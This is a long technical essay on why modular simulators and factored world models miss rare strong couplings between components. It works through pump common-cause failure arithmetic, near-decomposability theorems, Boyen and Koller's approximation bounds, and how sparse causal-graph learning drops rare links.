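# Rare strong couplings between components, and the failures that modular simulators miss

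## What a modular simulator assumes, and how a rare coupling escapes it

A modular simulator is a computer model that joins separate models of a system's parts through a limited set of specified links. Engineers use such simulators to design and test ships, cars and aircraft, and some proposals for approving AI systems rely on models with the same structure. The approach works well when the parts behave mostly independently, as they do in many systems most of the time. But in large blackouts, market crises and ecological collapses, parts that barely affected each other for years suddenly affect each other strongly. A simulator that has no link between those parts, or a link of the wrong strength, can put the probability of such an event near zero.

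A component is a part of a system that the modeller treats as a unit, such as a power line, a fund, a species or a vehicle. A coupling is the influence of one component's state on what another component does next. A rare strong coupling is weak or absent in almost all states and strong in a few.

Physical contact is a simple example of a coupling that comes and goes. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) took eight standard simulated robot tasks and used the simulator's equations to compute how much each state variable at one step affects each variable at the next. In four of the tasks, every possible influence appeared at least some of the time. In the other four, between 5 and 19 percent never did. Many influences switched on and off with the state. When a robot finger spins an object, for example, several vanish while the object turns freely and return when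 the finger touches it. Contacts happen constantly in these tasks, so anyone fitting a model has plenty of examples to learn from. A coupling that switches on one day in ten thousand is harder to learn because the data contain few examples of it, if any.

### The factored form

A factored world model is the probabilistic version of a modular simulator. Write s for the current state of everything, a for the action that an operator or agent takes, and s′ for the state one step later. The model gives the probability of the next state as a product with one term per component:

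P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ′ | parents of i)

Here sᵢ′ is the next state of component i, and the parents of i are the few variables in s and a on which sᵢ′ directly depends. The product assumes that only its parents influence component i within one step, and that the components' next states are independent given the current state and the action. A monolithic model makes neither assumption. It predicts the whole next state from the whole current state, without splitting the state into components.

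*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the factored form with a ring of computers, in which each computer's next state depends on its own state and that of one neighbour. A working machine stays up for another step with probability 0.95 if its neighbour is also working, and 0.475 if the neighbour is down. Leaving reboots aside, four such numbers describe each machine, so a ring of twenty needs 80, whereas a full table from every joint state to every other would need about a trillion. The factored form excludes only the couplings that the modeller left out, so it can represent this strong link between neighbours, and even a failure that travels all the way round the ring, one machine per step.

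Many engineers build modular simulators without writing down any probabilities. In co-simulation, each "simulation unit" replaces one part of the real system, taking inputs and producing behaviour over time, and an orchestrator moves data from the outputs of some units to the inputs of others (these definitions are from the survey *Co-simulation* (2017)). Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this method to stress-test a ship's collision-avoidance system. They link the units with a single equation, u = Ly, where y lists all the outputs, u lists all the inputs, and L is a connection matrix. A zero in L means that one output cannot directly influence one input, in calm weather and storms alike. Sitorus and colleagues also warn that tests of single subsystems provide limited evidence about the whole ship,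 since failures can arise from the interaction of subsystems that each work correctly.

### Why people build models in parts

The first reason to assume a system is modular is that learning a model of it then takes less data. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard result that the number of samples needed to learn a model grows with the number of joint states and actions, which multiplies with every variable added. If the system splits perfectly into components, earlier methods need samples in proportion to the sum of the component sizes. The paper's method can reduce the requirement to roughly the size of the largest component.

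Modularity also reduces computation, which let Guestrin and colleagues plan in problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. It makes reuse easier as well. Schweiger, Gomes and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation*, point out that each field already has mature tools for its own subsystems, and that companies can exchange sealed models without disclosing their contents. Sitorus and colleagues swap one collision-avoidance system for another by replacing a single unit. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to learned models, representing objects and their interactions separately and giving an agent skills it can recombine for longer tasks.

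People can also understand a modular model. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, contrasts a single undivided vector with a state that has a slot for each object, and expects the slotted state to be easier to intervene on and reason about. That matters a lot to anyone who has to sign off on a safety case.

A modular simulator assumes that the world is nearly decomposable, an idea the economist Herbert Simon made famous. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) describe the everyday version, in which most objects in a scene stay still, interactions are rare, and those that occur involve few objects. A model with no built-in modules has to learn this structure from data, and it may fail to. When Pandaram and colleagues trained a plain neural network on their robot tasks, it retained far more dependence between variables than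 the true equations contain.

The assumption that components don't interact is therefore usually a good one, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a modular simulator predicts what happens when they do. *Modeling What Changes* (2026) describes a model that first predicts which objects will move and then how they will move. Its predictions were 2.5 to 4.6 times as accurate as those of a monolithic network with about ten times as many parameters. Nearly all of that advantage came from objects that did not move. For the objects that moved, the model's error was no smaller than if it had predicted no movement at all.

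### Five units and one bad day in ten thousand

In a simple example, five identical pumps each fail with probability 1/1,000 on an ordinary day, independently of the others. On one day in 10,000, a shared stress such as a heatwave makes each fail with probability 1/2. This is a day-by-day version of a model that William Vesely proposed for nuclear plants, in which each component has its own failure rate, shocks arrive at random, and each shock disables each component with a fixed probability. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) derives the statistics for Vesely's model.

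The stress raises a single pump's daily failure probability from 0.001 to about 0.00105 (0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.5), a difference nobody would notice from that pump's maintenance log.

The simplest modular model has five separate pumps, each with the correct failure rate of 0.00105, and no links between them. The table compares the true frequency of joint failures with their frequency in this model.

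| Named pumps failing on the same day | True frequency | Frequency if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 2.6 years | once in 2.6 years | 1 |
| 2 | once in 105 years | once in 2,500 years | 24 |
| 3 | once in 220 years | once in 2.4 million years | 11,000 |
| 4 | once in 440 years | once in 2.3 billion years | 5 million |
| 5 | once in 880 years | once in 2.1 trillion years | 2.4 billion |

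The gap widens so fast because each additional pump halves the probability that all of them fail on a stress day, while under independence it divides that probability by about a thousand. The correlation between two pumps gives little warning of this, since it is only about 0.024, which most analysts would round to zero. An operator who sees one pump fail would correctly estimate the chance of a stress day at about 5 percent. If a second pump fails that same day, the chance rises to 96 percent.

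Two standard measures show how small the model's error looks on average. Both rest on log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened. A forecast that gave certainty to the actual outcome has a loss of zero; one that gave it a chance of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The KL divergence is the average extra log-loss from predicting with a model Q when the true distribution is P:

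D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. It is zero when the variables are independent.

For two pumps, the mutual information is the sum of three parts. Both pumps fail on the same day with probability 0.000026, which is 24 times the probability under the independent model. The logarithm of 24 is about 3.2, so these days contribute 0.000082. Days with exactly one failure contribute −0.000049, because the independent model makes them slightly too likely. Days with no failure contribute 0.000025. The total is about 0.00006 nats.

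For all five pumps together, the KL divergence is about 0.0005 nats a day, compared with a total daily log-loss of about 0.041 nats. By the usual score, the independent model is therefore roughly 1 percent worse than a perfect one. Its extra loss is 21.6 nats on a day when all five pumps fail, but this happens only once in 320,000 days, so it adds very little to the average.

### Three faults with one symptom

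A simulator can give a joint failure far too little probability for three different reasons, and each calls for its own repair.

A modular simulator may omit a dependence that exists in the world. Lu and colleagues model a wind farm with energy storage, whose state consists of the wind output, the electricity price and the storage level. Wind has some influence on the next price, but their factored model drops it because it is weak, so the next price depends only on the previous one. This may be acceptable for running the storage day to day, but the influence might not be weak on a night when wind supplies most of a region's power. More sampling may not reveal the omission, because the procedure estimates each component while holding the variables outside its parent list at an arbitrary default. If that default is an ordinary value, extra samples only improve the estimate for ordinary conditions.

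A model can also include a link but give it the wrong strength in extreme states. Suppose an analyst notices that when pump 1 fails, each of the others fails the same day about 2.5 percent of the time, and adds links of that strength. (The factored form needs a small modification to allow links within a single step.) The new model gives the right probability of joint failure for every pair that includes pump 1. But it underestimates the probability that all five fail together by a factor of about 8,000, because 2.5 percent is a weighted average of 0.1 percent on ordinary days and 50 percent on stress days, and a constant link applies that average to both. Checking modules one at a time will often miss errors like this. *ADIOSS Automatic Diagnostic Of System Simulations* (2026) considers a procedure that replaces one module of a vehicle simulation at a time and compares the results with a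 reference run. If someone has changed a threshold that the simulated drive never reaches, the comparison won't reveal the change.

The pumps as first described have an unmodelled common cause, a condition that raises the failure probability of several components at once without one acting on another. Atwood mentions a report that 96 reactor control rods failed to insert fully, possibly because oil leaked past 96 independent piston seals. "We do not believe in such a ..." Atwood writes, and assumes that the reporter had overlooked something the rods shared. Driving simulators can also omit common causes. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), they almost always vary physical parameters independently, so slippery roads and noisy sensors coincide only by chance, although a single rainstorm can cause both.

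Whether a common cause counts as a fault depends on what the model contains. In a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Parry, Paula and colleagues define common cause failures as dependent failures whose causes the model does not explicitly include. Adding the heatwave as a sixth component, and as a parent of all five pumps, makes the factored form exact. The difficulty is knowing to include it. Lange and Kording consider hidden common causes possible in almost any setting.

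Failure records alone may not show whether two pumps share a stress, such as hot weather, or whether one directly affects the other, because both can produce exactly the same table of outcomes. Deliberately switching off pump 1 and watching pump 2 distinguishes the two cases. Pump 2 fails more often if there is a direct link, but no more often than before if heat was the cause. The repairs also differ, because a barrier between the pumps can block a direct link but doesn't protect them from hot weather.

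Good engineering inside each component doesn't remove any of these faults. Schweiger and colleagues distinguish a co-simulation's accuracy from its validity. Accuracy is how closely its output follows the coupled model that its units and links imply, and validity is how well that model represents the real system. A simulator can therefore be perfectly accurate in this sense even though its implied model omits a coupling that exists in the real system.

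### Whether the error is systematic

The pump example shows that a modular model can understate joint failures by a factor of billions even when every component in it is right. It doesn't show that modular models usually do this, and they can also err in the other direction. If one component's failure takes load off another, leaving out the coupling makes joint failures look too frequent. The question is whether ordinary modular modelling systematically understates joint failures in real systems, and how anyone could tell.

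Monolithic models can miss rare events too, so switching to them may not solve the problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers trained single-network simulators of a walking robot on 10,000 rows of recordings, none of which contained a fall. At most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, while the same control policies fell in all 80 episodes of the physics test. The error came from the lack of falls in the training data, not from a split into components.

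A fair test therefore has to give a modular and a monolithic model the same data, in a setting where the true joint failure probability is known, and compare both models with it. Average log-loss is unsuitable for this comparison because the model of five independent pumps scores 99 percent of the way to perfect.

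## When treating the parts separately gives the right answer

Treating a system's parts separately provably gives nearly the right answer under certain conditions. The theorems usually use the strongest coupling and the average error, and both measures work poorly for systems with rare strong couplings.

### Nearly decomposable systems

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains the idea with a building. Its outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. A few days later, the whole building is at one temperature. In the first few hours, you could predict each room's temperatures fairly well while ignoring the other rooms. After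 that, one temperature reading per room is enough, because only a room's average temperature still affects its neighbours.

Simon called such systems nearly decomposable and thought they were common in nature and society. He mentioned an exception in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy.

The underlying theorem comes from Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. The computer scientist Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, writes its probabilistic version like this:

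x(t+1) = x(t)Q, where Q = Q* + εC

Here x(t) lists the probability of each state at step t, and Q is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. Q* is the same kind of table for a system whose states fall into separate blocks, with no movement between blocks. The term εC is the difference between the two tables, and ε is small. According to the theorem, the real system behaves almost like the separated one in the short run. In the long run, probability moves between blocks, but the states inside each block keep nearly the same relative probabilities they would have if the block were isolated.

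Dayar and Stewart's *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* reprints an eight-state example from Courtois. The states form three blocks, and the chance of leaving a block in one step is at most 0.001. The transition probabilities imply that even in the block that settles most slowly, an imbalance shrinks to 1 percent of its initial size in about 16 steps, whereas the system stays in a block for at least 1,000 steps on average. An analyst can therefore solve each block alone and then treat each one as a single state.

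The theorem assumes that the influences are linear and don't change over time. In Simon's building, the heat flow between two rooms is always the same multiple of their temperature difference. Suppose two rooms share a door whose latch fails above 70 degrees. Measurements on ordinary days would give a tiny ε, and an analyst who trusted it would wrongly predict that a fire in one room leaves the other cool. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, note that the theorems were known to hold only for linear relations and one class of nonlinear systems.

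Listing the joint states of the whole building would restore linearity, because the probabilities of the next states always depend linearly on the probabilities of the current ones. But the blocks would then be groups of joint states, such as "latch intact" and "latch failed", so the theorem would no longer justify a separate model for each room.

A model built from separate blocks can still capture a sudden collapse if the cause passes through the variables that connect the blocks. Courtois analysed a time-sharing computer, in which many users' programs compete for a processor and limited memory. He first solved for the fast traffic between levels of memory, then studied how the number of active programs changes over longer periods. The second stage showed that the system can be unstable, because congestion can lower the processor's efficiency and so cause more congestion. This result helped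 to explain thrashing, a severe loss of performance in overloaded computers.

### How weak is weak enough

Simon and Ando's theorem applies when the links between blocks are "sufficiently weak". Fisher and Ando explain that how weak they must be depends on how accurate an answer the user wants. Unless the answer must be exact, some non-zero coupling is weak enough. The user has to choose a standard of accuracy and then check that the system's coupling is weak enough to meet it.

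A link between two machines can have little effect on either machine's overall failure rate and still matter a lot for joint failures. Suppose machines A and B each fail with probability 0.001 on a given day, and that a failure of A adds 0.01 to B's failure probability that day. The link raises B's overall failure rate by only 1 percent, so someone planning B's maintenance can ignore it. But it raises the chance that both fail from one in a million to eleven in a million, so a safety analyst who ignored it would underestimate that chance by a factor of 11.

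*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) quantifies the error from treating blocks separately. The error depends on the maximum degree of coupling between blocks, how tightly each block is connected internally, and how sensitive each block's solution is to small changes.

Dayar and Stewart calculate the degree of coupling by adding up each state's probabilities of moving to another block and taking the largest total. In the eight-state example this is 0.001. If just one state had a 0.5 probability of leaving its block, the degree of coupling would be 0.5, even if the system entered that state once in a million steps. They expect the figure to be below about 0.1 in a nearly decomposable system. A single rare strong coupling can therefore put a system above that level even if its blocks are weakly coupled almost all the time.

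### Boyen and Koller's algorithm

A system with many components has too many joint states to list. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, start with a factored world model and ask how to track the system's state from incomplete observations. For example, someone monitoring a freeway has noisy sensor readings and wants to know what each vehicle is probably doing. The exact answer quickly becomes unmanageable, even when each component has only a few links. In one small example, variables that start out independent are all correlated by the third step.

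Boyen and Koller's algorithm stores a separate set of probabilities for each component, or for each small group of components. At every step it does the following:

1. It propagates the probabilities through the full model, including the links between components. This creates correlations.
2. It updates the result with any new observations.
3. It projects the result back to independent parts, by keeping each part's own probabilities and discarding the correlations between parts.

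The projection adds a small error each time, so one might expect the errors to accumulate until the answer is worthless. Boyen and Koller prove that randomness in the system prevents this. Their proof uses the mixing rate, γ. Take any two current states, a and b, and compare the probabilities of the next state y that follow from each. The mixing rate is the smallest overlap for any such pair:

γ = min over a, b of Σ_y min[P(y | a), P(y | b)]

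If γ is 0.2, any two starting states have at least 20 percent of their next-step probability in common. Boyen and Koller show that each step then reduces the KL divergence between the true and approximate probabilities by at least 20 percent. New observations don't increase it on average. If every projection adds at most ε nats, the expected error can never exceed

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

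With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.2, the limit is 0.005 nats, however long the algorithm runs.

The method worked well when Boyen and Koller tried it on a freeway-monitoring model with ten variables, which they split into two groups of five. It ran about 15 times as fast as exact calculation. The error averaged 0.0007 nats over a typical run, with occasional spikes as high as 0.065. The average error rose to 0.13 nats when the split ignored the model's links.

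The method performed far better on this system than the theory guaranteed. When components influence each other, the guaranteed mixing rate falls to (γ/r)^q, where r is the largest number of components that influence any one component, and q is the largest number that any one component influences. For the freeway model this rate was 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the error bound was 25 million times the error of a single projection. In *Approximate Separability for Weak Interaction in Dynamic Systems*, Pfeffer (2006) calls Boyen and Koller's bounds "quite weak" and unrepresentative of how the method performs in practice.

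The evidence for splitting the freeway model therefore comes mostly from test runs. A run of a thousand steps gives a good estimate of the average error, but it's unlikely to contain an event that happens once in a million steps. Boyen and Koller also warn that the error may be large after a very unlikely series of observations, although it shrinks afterwards. An emergency is likely to produce such a series.

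Boyen and Koller's result also covers a narrower kind of separation than Simon and Ando's. Simon and Ando compare a system with a version that has no links between blocks, whereas Boyen and Koller keep every link in the model and discard only the correlations the links have produced so far. Their ε/γ limit therefore doesn't bound the error of a simulator whose builders left out a link.

### How much correlation a link creates

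The 1998 analysis doesn't say how large the error of one projection will be. Boyen and Koller (1999), in *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, estimate it from the strength of the links. They show that when the algorithm splits two groups, the projection error is the mutual information between them. For groups i and j that were independent before the step, this is at most

I(i′ ; j′) ≤ 3 ln N × (1 − min[γᵢⱼ, γⱼᵢ])

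N is the number of joint states of the two groups, and γᵢⱼ is the mixing rate of the link from i to j. The mixing rate is the smallest overlap between j's possible futures when only i's state differs. If i has no influence on j, the overlap is complete and γᵢⱼ is 1, so a mixing rate near 1 means the link is weak.

Two components with ten states each have 100 joint states, and 3 ln 100 is about 13.8. If both links have a mixing rate of 0.999, the mutual information between the components is at most 0.014 nats, so treating them separately is safe by most standards of average accuracy.

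If one rare pair of states lowers the mixing rate to 0.1, the bound rises to about 12 nats. Two ten-state components can't have mutual information above ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the bound is useless. For two components of equal size, the bound is useless whenever the mixing rate is below 5/6.

The bound doesn't depend on how often the rare pair occurs. If the pair occurs once in 10,000 steps, it adds only about 0.001 nats to the mutual information, so the average error from treating the components separately may still be tiny. Neither number is much help to an analyst studying joint failures, because the bound is too loose to use and the average is small because the dangerous state is rare.

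When components share a common cause, a better option in Boyen and Koller's algorithm is to keep that cause as a variable and treat the components as independent given its value. Their examples are cars that respond to the same weather and stocks that follow the same market trend.

This works best when the shared condition changes slowly, because the bound gains a term for how unpredictably the condition changes from one step to the next. For a condition with two equally common values, that term is about 0.11 nats if the probability of switching at each step is 0.01, and about 1.4 nats if it is 0.5. The method therefore suits a week-long heatwave better than a sudden shock. In a test on a model of a water purification plant, Boyen and Koller reduced the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015 nats by letting neighbouring groups share variables.

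### Strong interactions that come and go

Boyen and Koller also analyse what they call sparse interaction, in which two components usually interact weakly but occasionally interact strongly. For example, cars on a freeway mostly have little effect on each other, but they interact strongly when one makes an emergency stop directly in front of another or tries to change into a lane that another car occupies.

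They represent this with a switch variable for each pair of components that can interact strongly. The switch is a parent of both components, and its value determines whether their next states follow a weak- or strong-interaction model. Like the heatwave in the pump example, the switch makes the factored form exact if the modeller knows to include it.

Tracking every such pair jointly all the time would be accurate but would take a lot of computation, since almost any two cars might meet. Boyen and Koller's extended algorithm merges the groups that contain two components, and tracks their joint probabilities, only when it detects a strong interaction between the two. If no further strong interaction occurs for d steps, it splits the groups again.

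The waiting period matters because the correlation outlasts the interaction. After one car brakes hard in front of another, their speeds remain related for a while. Boyen and Koller show that the mutual information remaining after d steps is at most

ln N × [(1 − γᵢᵢ)^d (1 − γⱼⱼ)^d + weak-link term]

Here γᵢᵢ and γⱼⱼ are self-mixing rates, which measure how quickly each component's own past stops affecting it. If both are 0.2, the first term is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 at each step and falls below 1 percent of its initial value after 11 steps. The weak-link term doesn't shrink this way, because the ordinary links keep creating a little correlation. For ten-state components with a weak-link mixing rate of 0.999, this term contributes about 0.04 nats.

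Recovery can take much longer. If the self-mixing rates are 0.01, the same decline takes about 230 steps. Rates could easily be this low after a serious failure, since a burnt-out machine tends to stay burnt out until someone replaces it.

Merging also takes much more computation if a disturbance spreads to many components. Two ten-state components have 100 joint states, five have 100,000, and ten have 10 billion. The method suits brief interactions among a few components better than a cascade that reaches many before the first correlations have faded.

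Boyen and Koller's analysis depends on the strong assumption that the algorithm can detect strong interactions when they occur. They suggest several ways to do this. A sensor might detect a car's turn signal, or the agent doing the monitoring might know that its own action will cause an interaction. More generally, the algorithm could calculate the error from treating two components as independent, although this takes a lot of computation.

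That last method can only find interactions that the model contains. If the modeller didn't know that two components could affect each other, the calculation will indicate that splitting them is harmless. A sensor doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone has to know which signal to watch for and which components to merge when it appears. Boyen and Koller's method is a good way to handle a known coupling that is usually inactive, but not to discover an unknown one.

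### Accurate parts and inaccurate combinations

Pfeffer asks when separate tracking gives the right probabilities for each component, even if it gets their combinations wrong. One sufficient condition is separability. If component Z depends on X and Y, its next state is separable when

P(Z | X, Y) = w P(Z | X) + (1 − w) P(Z | Y)

for some weight w. One can think of Z as responding to either X or Y at any given step, but never to the two in combination. If every component has this property, Boyen and Koller's algorithm predicts each one exactly, as long as no new observations come in. In Pfeffer's experiments on small random models, errors were also low when the models were only partly separable.

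The most separable split of a system can differ from the one its diagram suggests. Pfeffer built a six-variable model that appears to consist of two groups of three with a few links between them. Splitting it that way gave an average error of 0.038 in the probability of one variable. A less obvious split into three pairs reduced the error to 0.018.

Many safety-critical arrangements are far from separable. If a component fails only when both of its neighbours are down, the effect of losing one neighbour depends entirely on whether the other is down. On Pfeffer's scale, where 1 means fully separable, such a component scores 0.5. Even full separability ensures only that the individual probabilities are right, and the joint failure probability can still be badly wrong, as with the five independent pumps.

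A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such errors. Let p be the true probability of some event and q its probability in the model. Grouping all outcomes into "the event happens" and "it doesn't" can't increase the KL divergence, so

D(P ‖ Q) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose that p is one in a million and q is one in a trillion. The logarithm of p/q is 13.8, but the formula multiplies it by p, so the first term is 0.0000138. The second term is about −0.000001. A model with a KL divergence of just 0.000013 nats can therefore understate the event's probability by a factor of a million.

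The same divergence gives much better protection to common events, as the table shows.

| True probability | Lowest modelled probability at 0.000013 nats | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,180 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 900,000 | 9 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 million |

Errors of this kind can be large even when the links satisfy Boyen and Koller's condition for weak interaction. Suppose component B never fails while A is working, but fails with probability 0.001 at the next step if A is down. The link has a mixing rate of 0.999, so it counts as weak. If A is down 0.1 percent of the time and stays down for the next step, both are down together with probability one in a million. Projecting to independent parts multiplies A's probability of 0.001 by B's probability of one in a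 million, which gives one in a billion. The projection underestimates the probability of joint failure by a factor of a thousand, while introducing an error of only 0.000007 nats.

Boyen and Koller's 1998 paper contains a stricter measure that would detect this error. For each state, it divides the probability before projection by the probability after it, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. The measure is the largest of these logarithms rather than their average. If it is 0.1, the projection can't lower any event's probability by more than about 10 percent. For A and B it is at least 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000. But both probabilities come from the same model, so the measure can't detect a link missing from that model.

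## Why models fitted to data drop rare couplings

An engineer who doesn't know which components affect each other can use a learning algorithm to find out. The algorithm tries different links on a log of past states and keeps those that improve its predictions. This works well for links that often matter. But the log may contain no example of a rare strong coupling. Even if it does, including the link barely improves the model's average score, so the algorithm may leave it out to avoid the extra parameters.

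### Too few examples

Suppose a coupling switches on with probability one in a million at each step, independently of earlier steps. The probability that a log of n steps contains no example of it is

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

For a million steps, this chance is 37 percent. A modeller who wants a 95 percent chance of at least one example needs about 3 million steps. The pumps from the earlier example face a shared heatwave on one day in 10,000, so ten years of daily records have a 69 percent chance of containing no such day.

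Researchers often train world models on logs no longer than this. Pandaram and colleagues recorded a million steps for each of their eight robot tasks. The box-pushing experiments in *Modeling What Changes* used 250 episodes of 100 steps for each set-up, or 25,000 steps. A coupling that occurs once in a million steps would be absent from 97.5 percent of logs that long.

A longer log helps only if it covers the states where things go wrong. Pandaram and colleagues recorded controllers that already performed their tasks well, which they list as a limitation. A skilled controller seldom enters those states, so even a very long log can contain little information about them. The records of a well-run factory lack this information for the same reason.

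### The price of an extra link

If the log does contain an example, the modeller has to decide whether the link is worth including. An extra parameter almost always lets a model fit its log a little better, even when it only fits noise, so modellers usually require a minimum improvement. One standard rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model with k parameters as

log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n

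For a million steps, each parameter must therefore improve the log-likelihood by at least 6.9 nats.

Suppose that including the coupling gains 10 nats each time it switches on, so the model gives the actual outcome 22,000 times as much probability as it would without the coupling. If the coupling switches on once per million steps on average, the expected gain over a million steps is 10 nats. If it needs two parameters, perhaps one for when it switches on and one for its strength, the BIC penalty is 13.8 nats. BIC therefore rejects the coupling unless the log contains at least two examples.

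| Steps in the log | Chance of no example | Expected gain from the link | Penalty for two parameters | Chance that BIC rejects the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 nat | 11.5 nats | 99.5% |
| 1 million | 37% | 10 nats | 13.8 nats | 74% |
| 3 million | 5% | 30 nats | 14.9 nats | 20% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 100 nats | 16.1 nats | 0.05% |

The expected gain grows in proportion to the length of the log, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that length. The two are equal at about 1.4 million steps. BIC therefore delays the discovery of a rare coupling but doesn't prevent it.

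BIC arguably penalises such links too heavily. It is a large-sample approximation that assumes every step carries information about every parameter, but only one step in a million carries much information about this link. A full Bayesian calculation would usually penalise the two parameters less, although it would also include the modeller's prior belief about whether the link exists. Many researchers use a sparsity prior, which assumes that most possible links are absent. If a modeller expects only one candidate link in 1,000 to be real, that belief adds a penalty of 6.9 nats.

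### One fixed graph

The simplest learned factored model uses one graph of links for the whole dataset. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, decide whether variable i belongs in the graph as a parent of variable j by predicting j's next value twice. One prediction uses the action and the whole state, and the other leaves out i. The average difference in log-probability estimates the conditional mutual information, which is the information that i adds to everything else:

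CMI = average of ln [P(sⱼ′ | s, a) / P(sⱼ′ | s without sᵢ, a)]

They keep the link if this average is at least a chosen threshold.

Removing weak links can help a model stay accurate in unfamiliar states. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A monolithic model may learn accidental correlations between the clock and the doors, then mispredict a door at a time of day that wasn't in its training data. In their two simulated environments, the pruned model was about as accurate in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. The accuracy of monolithic models fell by 60 to 90 percent in some of the more complex cases.

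A fixed threshold on the average gain is much worse than BIC at keeping rare couplings. A gain of 10 nats once in a million steps averages 0.00001 nats per step. FIOC-WM, the object-based world model in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, offers this kind of test as an option, with thresholds from 0.02 to 0.15. If an algorithm applied even the lowest of these to an average over the whole dataset, a coupling that gains 10 nats each time it switches on would have to do so at least once every 500 steps to pass. Collecting more data wouldn't help a rarer coupling, because its average gain would stay below the threshold.

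Other methods also average over the dataset. The method in *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (2021) estimates whether each pair of objects is interacting at each step, then builds an overall graph from the pairs with the highest averages. In *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains*, Chuck, Black and colleagues (2023) score how much one object's state improves predictions of another's, averaged over all recorded steps. One of their test cases is the video game Breakout, where a player typically takes 20 to 100 actions between bounces of the ball. If the ball touches the paddle on one step in 100, the average is a hundredth of the improvement at contact.

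An algorithm can instead penalise the number of links directly, but someone must choose the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier method of this type was hard to tune, because a large penalty often made predictions of rare events less accurate and a small one left in accidental correlations from frequent events.

Keeping every link that could ever matter isn't a good solution either. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) point out in *SPARTAN* that any two vehicles can affect each other when they are close together, so a fixed graph of traffic would have to connect every vehicle to every other. The model would then lose most of the advantages of being modular.

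### How sparse the true dynamics are

Sparsity priors assume that most variables in real causal systems don't directly influence each other. Wang and Huang (2025) state this as a general fact in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*. Lange and Kording add that when everyday objects do interact, only some of their properties change.

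The robot tasks that Pandaram and colleagues analysed are a test of this claim. They counted a link between two state variables as permanently absent if a tiny change in one never affected the other's next value at any recorded step. Four tasks had such links. They made up 17 of 324 links for a running cheetah, the same for a running two-legged walker, 30 of 256 for a swimmer, and 3 of 16 (18.75 percent) for a reaching arm. Every motor command affected every state variable at least sometimes.

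Even these small figures are upper limits. If an influence appears only in states that the expert controllers never visited, the method counts it as permanently absent. Pandaram and colleagues had the exact equations and still couldn't use recorded states to distinguish a rare link from a nonexistent one, and an algorithm that has only the recorded states is in a worse position.

Other influences appeared and disappeared depending on the state, as in the spinning-finger task. In another task, a robot has to catch a ball tied to a cup by a string. Many influences vanish while the string is slack and return when it pulls tight or the ball lands in the cup. In the cheetah task, the pattern of influences follows the animal's gait. An influence that vanished usually returned within 50 steps, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

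Pandaram and colleagues also tried adding sparsity to a neural network during training. A penalty on all influences made the network sparser but its predictions worse. When they penalised only the influences known to be zero, the network became sparser without losing accuracy. They warn that a sparsity prior that is too strong or doesn't match the environment could block important interactions.

### Graphs that change with the state

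If links come and go, the obvious alternative is to let the graph change at every step. SPARTAN does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer normally predicts each object's next state from a weighted mixture of information about all the objects. SPARTAN instead switches each connection fully on or off. From the current state, it calculates a vector qᵢ for the object whose future it is predicting and a vector kⱼ for each object that might influence it. The link from j to i is on with probability

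σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the network has several layers, information can also travel from j to i through a third object. SPARTAN therefore counts every route through the layers, by multiplying their link matrices A₁ to A_L after adding the identity matrix I to each:

Ā = (A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

Training minimises the average number of routes, subject to the average prediction error being no higher than that of a fully connected model. In practice, Lei and colleagues multiply the excess error by a weight λ, which rises when the error is above this target and falls when it is below.

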